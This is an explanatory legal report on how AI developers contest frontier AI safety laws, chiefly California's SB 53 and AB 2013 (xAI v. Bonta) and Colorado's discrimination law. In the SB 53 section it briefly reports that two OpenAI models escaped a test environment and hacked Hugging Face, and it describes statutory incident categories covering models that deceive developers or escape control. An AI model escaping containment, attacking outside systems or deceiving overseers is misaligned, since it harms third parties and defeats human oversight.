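# How AI developers contest government safety restrictions in court, in arbitration and through trade law

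## The safety rules at issue and the ways to challenge them

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Lawmakers usually define such a model by the amount of computation used to train it, and sometimes also by its developer's revenue. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) adopted laws that require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some places, submit to outside checks. A developer that objects to such a rule can sue, bring an arbitration claim, or persuade its home government to treat the rule as a trade dispute.

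Most of these rules are precautionary. They impose duties before harm has occurred, based on incomplete evidence of risk. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench bad policy while waiting too long may leave people exposed. California responded by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, with public bodies checking the claims. This is sensible policy, but in litigation the state may have to justify a rule before it has the evidence that the rule is partly meant to collect.

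### The California template

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier rules. Newsom signed the milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Its starting date is January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

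The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the statute's duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

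Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model). About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

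These rules all concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

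SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it writes for itself, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The law sets no maximum level of risk, but a company that has promised in its framework to hold back a model above some danger threshold breaks the law if it releases the model anyway.

The incident rules are narrow too. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode triggered no duty under SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The following month OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training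 or evaluation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two other measures from that legislative session, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognized system of AI auditing. In November Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had yet to secure.

### New York and Illinois

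New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revision on March 27, 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revision as aligning the act with California law. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the bar on releases and adopts California's definitions almost word for word.

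New York went beyond California in two ways that matter for litigation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting duties, and developers could challenge each new rule in court. The act also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

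Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Bills in both other states had included an outside check at some point, but it was dropped. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports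 that New York's provision was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

In all three states, the attorney general brings the main penalty cases, and those penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no such fine if it fails to do so. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three statutes now amount to a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. Two of the three laws, the New York and Illinois acts, do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

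### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that line. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties add to those for general-purpose models in general, such as preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

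A voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. CSIS finds that the EU regime covers more models and more risks than any US state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. However, the EU regime does not require outside evaluation in every case, and the Illinois audit requirement is stricter on that point.

| Law | Applies from | Developers covered | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
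|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York |
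| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others by designation | Without undue delay; the Code sets deadlines by severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines in the last column differ greatly between Europe and the United States. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the European maximum is €300 million. The American fines are small enough that a company suing over a state law is probably more worried about what it must disclose, or about the precedent, than about the fine.

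### Four kinds of rule

The rules can be sorted into four groups by what they require of a developer. A disclosure rule requires it to publish or report information, such as California's transparency report. A testing rule requires it to assess a model, or let others assess it, against stated risks. The AI Act, for example, requires adversarial testing. An output rule concerns what a model may or must produce. The law firm Akerman puts Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, in this group because it considers the act an attempt to tell developers what their models should say or do. A release restriction forbids, delays or attaches conditions to the training or release of a model. The clearest American example is the federal export directive of June 12, 2026, which blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

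Statutes mix these kinds of rules, and their wording can make one kind look like another. New York's filing requirement is in substance a disclosure rule with a daily $1,000 fine, though it reads like a release restriction because a large developer may not operate without a current statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The Illinois audit is harder to classify. It is at most an indirect testing rule, because the auditor checks whether the company has done what the statute and its own framework require and need not test the model.

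The kind of rule affects which complaint a company can make. A company required to publish a risk assessment can object that the state is forcing it to speak. If a rule blocks a product's release, the company loses sales and may argue that officials exceeded their powers or acted without evidence.

### Who can challenge a rule, and where

Every challenge raises five questions: who may bring it, when, before which body, how closely that body examines the government's reasons, and what the winner gets.

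In the United States, a developer can challenge a rule in federal court if the rule injures it. A credible threat of enforcement is enough, so developers can sue before they are fined, and suits often arrive around the date a law takes effect. Trade associations can sue on behalf of their members. The federal government can also sue. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm DWT considers the California and New York acts prime targets.

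EU law has stricter time limits. An annulment action asks the EU courts to strike down an act of an EU institution. A company normally has two months to bring one, and the act must be addressed to the company or concern it directly (and, for legislation, individually). The deadline for challenging the AI Act itself passed in 2024. A developer would now wait for a decision against it, such as a designation or a fine, then challenge that decision before the General Court in Luxembourg and argue that the underlying provision is invalid. If a national rule exempts a competitor, a company can also complain to the Commission that the exemption is state aid, a selective advantage that EU law generally forbids without approval.

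Only governments can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a developer has to lobby its own government to bring one. In the United States, it can petition the Trade Representative to investigate a foreign rule under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a process in which the US government both makes the complaint and decides whether to retaliate. In investor-state arbitration, a company can bring a claim itself if a treaty protects its investment in the country concerned. It usually has to try to settle the dispute first, often for six months. The claim then goes to a tribunal, typically of three arbitrators.

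The remedies also differ. An American court can suspend a law or bar its enforcement, though since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* an injunction ordinarily protects only those who sued. It can also strike one provision and leave the rest, and the California and New York statutes contain severability clauses providing for this. The EU courts can annul a decision and cancel or reduce a fine. In a state aid case, the competitor usually has to repay its advantage. A government that wins at the WTO obtains a ruling that the other side should change its measure and, if it does not, permission to retaliate, commonly with tariffs. An investment tribunal generally awards money and leaves the law in place.

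### How closely American courts look

The outcome of a challenge to a US state law often depends on how demanding a test the court applies. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, so developers can invoke it against a duty to publish. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, is the default where a law dictates the content of speech. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, which in principle means that it uses the least restrictive means available.

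Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny under the test from the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision. The state's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. That standard lets the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not unduly burden the speaker.

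Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, show how much the choice of test can affect the outcome. In 2019 the court applied *Zauderer* and upheld a city's requirement that phone shops warn customers about radiation guidelines. It later applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, and blocked it, because the reports required companies to give opinions about harmful content. A published assessment of catastrophic risk resembles both the phone warning and the reports on risks to children.

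Rules that do not affect speech usually face a much easier test, under which the state needs only a rational link to a legitimate aim. Whether or not a state rule affects speech, a developer can also argue that valid federal law displaces it (preemption), or that it discriminates against or unduly burdens trade between states (the dormant Commerce Clause). When a developer challenges a federal agency's order, the judge asks whether the agency stayed within its powers and gave a reasoned explanation. EU courts review technical questions in a broadly similar way. They check the facts and the law, but on complex assessments they look for manifest error and do not substitute their own view.

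### The preliminary injunction

Most American AI cases so far have depended on an early request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case proceeds. Final judgment can take years, and by then a company without an injunction will have published whatever it wanted to keep private. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, the company must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

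The first part, likelihood of success, usually matters most, and it depends on the level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to defend its law in detail from the start. Irreparable harm means harm that money could not later repair. Ordinary lost revenue often fails this test, but the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable, which gives developers a reason to frame their objections as speech claims. A trade secret is also hard to recover once published. The last two parts, the balance of hardships and the public interest, merge when the opponent is the government, and here a judge weighs the danger of suspending a safety rule. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that raises only "serious questions" about the law can still obtain an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements.

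A judge ruling at this stage predicts the outcome of the case but does not decide it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a request by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to suspend a California law on training data, but he added that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. The law stayed in effect, and xAI appealed.

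## xAI against California: can a state make developers disclose?

The law in that suit, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to build their systems. It does not address catastrophic risk, but the case bears directly on frontier rules because it is the first challenge to a transparency law as applied to the AI industry. Lawyers who filed a brief against xAI warn in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that if xAI wins on its speech claim, other companies will know how to attack SB 53 and every similar state law.

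xAI filed *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, naming California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28. Until one comes, AB 2013 stays in force. xAI now calls itself SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the case keeps the old name.

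### What AB 2013 requires and what developers published

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The requirement applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. AB 2013 has no revenue or computing threshold, so it covers far more developers than SB 53. It exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defense.

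The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. Most are plain facts, such as who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain (a range is enough), whether they include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose. Two topics require the developer to explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

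AB 2013 does not specify how detailed disclosures must be, and Sokhansanj (2026) noted in January, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, that the attorney general had issued no guidance. The statute also has no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

The companies' disclosures were very general. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection starting around 2018. Anthropic also posted a disclosure, and Sokhansanj describes both as high-level, especially OpenAI's. xAI posted its own on December 30, the day after it sued, and it also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI said this revealed no trade secrets but argued that full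 compliance would require it to disclose more, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

These postings weaken xAI's case in practice, because if a page of generalities satisfies the law, it is hard to see what secret the company stands to lose. However, California has never said that such a page is enough, and it declined to rule out enforcement against xAI. Judge Bernal held that this gave xAI a credible fear of enforcement and therefore standing to sue, which was the only point xAI won.

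### Why the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech

xAI's speech claim starts from the right to stay silent, which covers companies as well as individuals and facts as well as opinions. Nutrition labels and drug warnings escape strict scrutiny because courts have carved out more lenient rules for commerce.

The most lenient rule comes from *Zauderer*, a case about Ohio's requirement that lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services say whether a losing client would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to consumers. An advertiser therefore has little constitutional interest in leaving out a fact that would stop an advertisement from misleading them.

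*NIFLA v. Becerra* narrowed that rule in 2018. California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, to make disclosures about services. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. They struck down required cancer warnings for acrylamide (a chemical that forms in cooked food) and glyphosate (a weedkiller) because scientists disagreed about the risk, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. A warning about AI risk could face the same objection.

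Under *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test, a company can use evidence to contest whether the law directly advances the state's interest and whether it goes further than necessary.

Judge Bernal started with the strictest standard. AB 2013 makes a company speak directly to the public, and under a 2025 Ninth Circuit precedent, he treated such a rule as subject to strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. That precedent, the opinion by Koh (2025) in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report and justify their prices. It interpreted commercial speech broadly to include product information that buyers can use, even if nobody is advertising anything. Bernal found that training-data summaries count as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models.

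xAI had objected that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data and so influence what its models say. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill. No legislator had said it, and the statute contains nothing of the kind.

Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. His choice is debatable because the Ninth Circuit had held in 2019, in the phone-radiation case, that *Zauderer* also applies when the state is not trying to prevent deception. If Bernal had followed that ruling, California would have been in a considerably stronger position.

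### A "distinct possibility" of winning

Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's claim that the information was useless to consumers. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might reasonably want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown, on the evidence before him, that it was likely to win.

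Under his ruling, xAI could still win later if evidence shows that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that California could achieve its aim with a narrower rule. Satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a sufficient interest, so the state may have to prove that people use the summaries. That is the reason for the "distinct possibility." A state that accepts vaguer summaries reduces the burden on developers but also weakens the evidence that the summaries help anyone, so either side could cite OpenAI's posting.

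Bernal later paused the proceedings in his court until the appeal ends, so neither side has yet had the chance to build that record.

### The social media law that failed

In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a different California disclosure law, AB 587, which Elon Musk's social media company had challenged. The law required platforms to report how they moderated categories of content that the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. The trial judge had upheld it under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

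According to the court, a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, so a state could probably require the platform to publish them. AB 587 went further by making platforms restate their practices in the state's categories and so reveal their opinions on disputed political subjects.

Most of AB 2013 falls on the safe side of that line. A developer that reports how many images it used takes no political position. xAI's best argument from the text concerns the two topics about purposes, since a purpose is closer to a reason than to a fact. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That seems right, although the purpose might be more controversial if a developer filtered out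 political or sexual material.

### When disclosure takes property

xAI's other main claim concerns money. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. A trade secret has value only while competitors do not know it, so forced publication can destroy the whole of it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

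In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government's disclosure of them can be a taking. Monsanto had given federal regulators data about its pesticides in order to sell them, and a later law allowed the regulators to disclose some of it. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. It refused to block the law because Monsanto could seek compensation instead.

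*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more useful to xAI. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists on health grounds. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down as a taking, even though tobacco companies had reason to expect regulation. One judge would have treated any forced disclosure of a trade secret as a taking, without weighing the interests on each side. The decision does not bind courts in California.

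In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the automatic rule and found that drug companies work in such a heavily regulated industry that they could not reasonably expect to keep these secrets. California applied the same reasoning to xAI, arguing that the company should have expected closer regulation even though generative AI is new. This looks like the weakest part of the state's defense. AB 2013 covers models released from 2022, more than two years before Governor Newsom signed it, and generative AI was not a heavily regulated industry then.

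Bernal did not need to resolve this, because xAI had not identified a trade secret. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but held that xAI's pleading was too abstract. xAI could fix this with specific allegations, filed under seal if necessary. A selection of public material can itself be a secret, which weakens the objection, raised by critics and pressed in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), that much of the data belongs to other people.

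xAI's vagueness claim did not persuade Bernal. The company argued that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that the law's list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that a law may be clear enough without a complete list. He left some questions for a fuller record, such as whether "development" data means more than "training" data.

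### The argument on appeal

xAI set out its position most fully in a different case. After losing in the Ninth Circuit, the drug companies asked the Supreme Court to hear their challenge to the Oregon law, and xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supported them. The core of the argument is that the Ninth Circuit's idea of commercial speech has no limit. Almost any fact about a company might influence some buyer. Consumers might like to know how Rolex sets its prices, whether Apple's suppliers obey labor laws, or what a carmaker privately thinks of a rival's SUV. If usefulness to buyers is enough to make speech commercial, every company that sells something has less right to silence than everyone else.

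xAI then argues in its brief that the test itself is circular. If a state says its interest is informing consumers, any law that makes companies inform them will advance that interest, so the state always wins. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, made a similar complaint as an appeals judge in 2014, although he voted to uphold the meat-labeling rule in that case. xAI also points to an asymmetry, since a court would almost certainly have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had forbidden drug companies to explain their prices.

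In its appeal against AB 2013, xAI adds that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

California replies that information helping consumers choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state adds that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has still not named a secret it would have to publish.

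The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends speakers against the government, so its support for California carries some weight. In its brief, as summarized in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that one purpose of the First Amendment is to promote accurate information about products. A few large companies control what the public knows about generative AI, so on this view a disclosure law serves free speech, and judges should review it leniently unless it unduly burdens the company's own expression.

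Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology address xAI's arguments more directly. They accuse xAI of leaving out the word "usually" from the Supreme Court's statement that commercial speech is "usually" defined as a proposal for a transaction. They answer the point about silence by saying that disclosure laws exist because sellers keep quiet about things they would rather not mention, such as saturated fat in food. xAI writes its own summary and can add whatever context it likes, unlike a shopkeeper who must post a warning drafted by the state. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets, which makes it harder for xAI to deny that the summary resembles an ingredient label.

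California has the stronger argument on AB 2013 itself under current Ninth Circuit law, but the Supreme Court could change that law. The Court has asked the federal government whether to take the Oregon case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, and a ruling for the drug companies would remove the precedent Bernal relied on.

### The climate ruling supplies a limit

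Nine days before the xAI argument, a divided Ninth Circuit panel partly answered the question of limits in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. Like Bernal's order, the ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction.

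The panel allowed California to require reports on a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2). These are facts about the company's operations that matter to investors, so the panel applied intermediate scrutiny. It also had evidence from studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

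The rest likely fails. The panel applied strict scrutiny to the disclosure of emissions from suppliers and customers (Scope 3), which concern other people's conduct, and to SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel objected to making companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should affect their business. Those are value-laden judgments on a contested subject, made within a framework set by the state.

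| Rule reviewed by the Ninth Circuit | What companies had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley phone ordinance (2019) | A warning about radiation guidelines | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| California AB 587 (2024) | How they moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Strict | Blocked |
| Oregon drug-price law (2025) | Prices and the reasons for them | Intermediate | Upheld |
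| California SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 (2026) | Their own emissions and those from purchased energy | Intermediate | In force for now |
| California SB 253, Scope 3 (2026) | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| California SB 261 (2026) | Climate-related financial risks | Strict | Blocked |

The ruling mostly helps California defend AB 2013. A developer chooses its own training data, so a summary of that data looks more like Scope 1 than Scope 3. The ruling also weakens xAI's claim that the Ninth Circuit recognizes no limit, because the panel has now enforced one. SB 53 is harder for California to defend because some of its requirements fall within that limit and others fall outside it.

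### SB 53, duty by duty

The basic transparency report is the easiest part of SB 53 to defend. A model's intended uses and restrictions are product information of the kind AB 2013 requires, and customers plainly use it. A court would probably apply *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, and the state should win under either.

**Confidential incident reports** are also fairly safe. The developer describes something that has already happened, and tells a state office rather than the public. Bernal's reasoning toward strict scrutiny began with the fact that AB 2013 compels speech to the public, which a confidential reporting rule does not do. But the California law on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked, described earlier, also kept companies' assessments confidential, and the court still objected to making companies give opinions. The periodic summaries of risks from internal use are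 therefore more open to challenge than the incident reports, because they contain predictions.

The redactions SB 53 permits answer most of the property claim. A developer can black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, and the state must keep them out of its own public reports. AB 2013 gives developers no express right to withhold trade secrets. Timing also helps the state, because a company that releases a model after SB 53 took effect knows what it must disclose, much as Monsanto did after 1978. Redaction is less of an answer to the speech claim, since the right to stay silent is not limited to secrets, but it helps the state argue that it demands no more than it needs.

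The **published framework** is harder to classify. Requiring a company to adopt and follow a safety plan regulates conduct, which usually faces only the easy rational-link test, but publishing the plan is speech. In *X Corp.* the court suggested that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies, and xAI published a frontier AI framework on December 30, 2025. But SB 53 also specifies what the plan must cover, including how the company judges whether a capability could contribute to a catastrophe. A challenger would compare this to AB 587 and argue that the state is making it discuss a disputed subject in the state's terms. California could point to the Oregon case, where the court allowed a state to demand reasons as well as numbers when they concerned the company's own product.

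The requirement most vulnerable to challenge is that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These assessments use immature methods to forecast rare events, on a question that divides experts, which is very close to what the climate panel objected to in SB 261. The summaries are also less closely tied to a sale than disclosures of intended uses, because the people at risk in a catastrophe are mostly not the customers.

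California could point out that the risk comes from the developer's own product, as it did in the phone case, and that SB 53 defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage. A company need not say how society should respond, and it can say that it thinks the risk is negligible. These points might persuade a court to treat the summary as a safety disclosure, though the question seems open. If they failed and strict scrutiny applied, the state would have great difficulty defending the law. Few would deny that preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The climate panel suggested two alternatives, encouraging voluntary disclosure and regulating emissions directly. Both have counterparts here, since the leading developers already publish safety documents for new models and a state could restrict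 dangerous models directly. The disclosure requirement could therefore be struck down because direct restrictions were available, even if the legislature chose disclosure as the milder option.

If California lost in court on this duty, the rest of SB 53 could survive because the law has a severability clause. The state could also redraft the duty to require facts instead of judgments, along the lines Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend. A developer would then publish which tests it ran, who ran them and what the scores were, and would send its estimate of the danger to the state in confidence. The public would no longer see that estimate, which is arguably the most useful part of the report.

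## xAI against Colorado and Minnesota: rules on what a model may produce

California's AB 2013 and SB 53 require developers to describe their models but largely let developers decide what the models produce. In 2026 xAI sued two other states over laws that restrict output. Colorado's law required developers to guard against discriminatory results when people use AI for decisions such as hiring, and Minnesota's banned tools that turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude. By October neither state could enforce its law against xAI, although no court had ruled on whether either law was constitutional. Colorado promised not to enforce its law and then repealed it, and a federal appeals court suspended Minnesota's without giving reasons.

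### Colorado's duty of care

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024, and after a delay it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as schooling, jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". They also had to document their work on bias and publish a summary of how they managed the risk. Companies that used the systems had similar duties. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

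The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on grounds such as race, age or disability. Because of the word "impact", a developer could be liable for unequal results that nobody intended. The definition excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

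The law covered general-purpose chatbots if people used them for such decisions. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) accepts that its chatbot, Grok, is covered, because recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. xAI argues that the law would even cover a judge who asks a chatbot to list clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet.

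### xAI's four claims

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, on four constitutional grounds. The main one is freedom of speech. To comply, xAI argues, it would have to retrain or constrain Grok, for example by reweighting its training data, and so change what Grok tells people about contested subjects. It adds that the diversity exemption makes the law favor one viewpoint, since Colorado penalizes some unequal results and permits others. A separate speech count attacks the disclosure duties, on much the same grounds as the California case.

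The second claim is that the law burdens interstate commerce by regulating AI work done entirely outside Colorado. The third is that the law is too vague, because it leaves terms such as "historical discrimination" for the attorney general to define. The fourth is that the diversity exemption violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by allowing discrimination in favor of some groups.

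Colorado never had to answer these claims in court, but it had some good replies. The definition covers only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so the state could have argued that the law asked developers to help prevent results that other statutes already forbid. It could also have said that hiring and lending are conduct. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. This reply works well for software that ranks job applicants but less well for a chatbot that answers millions of unrelated questions, because changing the chatbot to improve its hiring advice might affect its answers on other subjects.

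### The federal government joins the case

The Trump administration already opposed the Colorado law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in place of differing state rules. The order criticized Colorado's law by name, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. It also told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's founding memo of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), allows the task force to challenge a state law on the grounds that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

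On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department relied only on equal protection, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that the law compels discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system by race or sex to even them out. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorizes discrimination.

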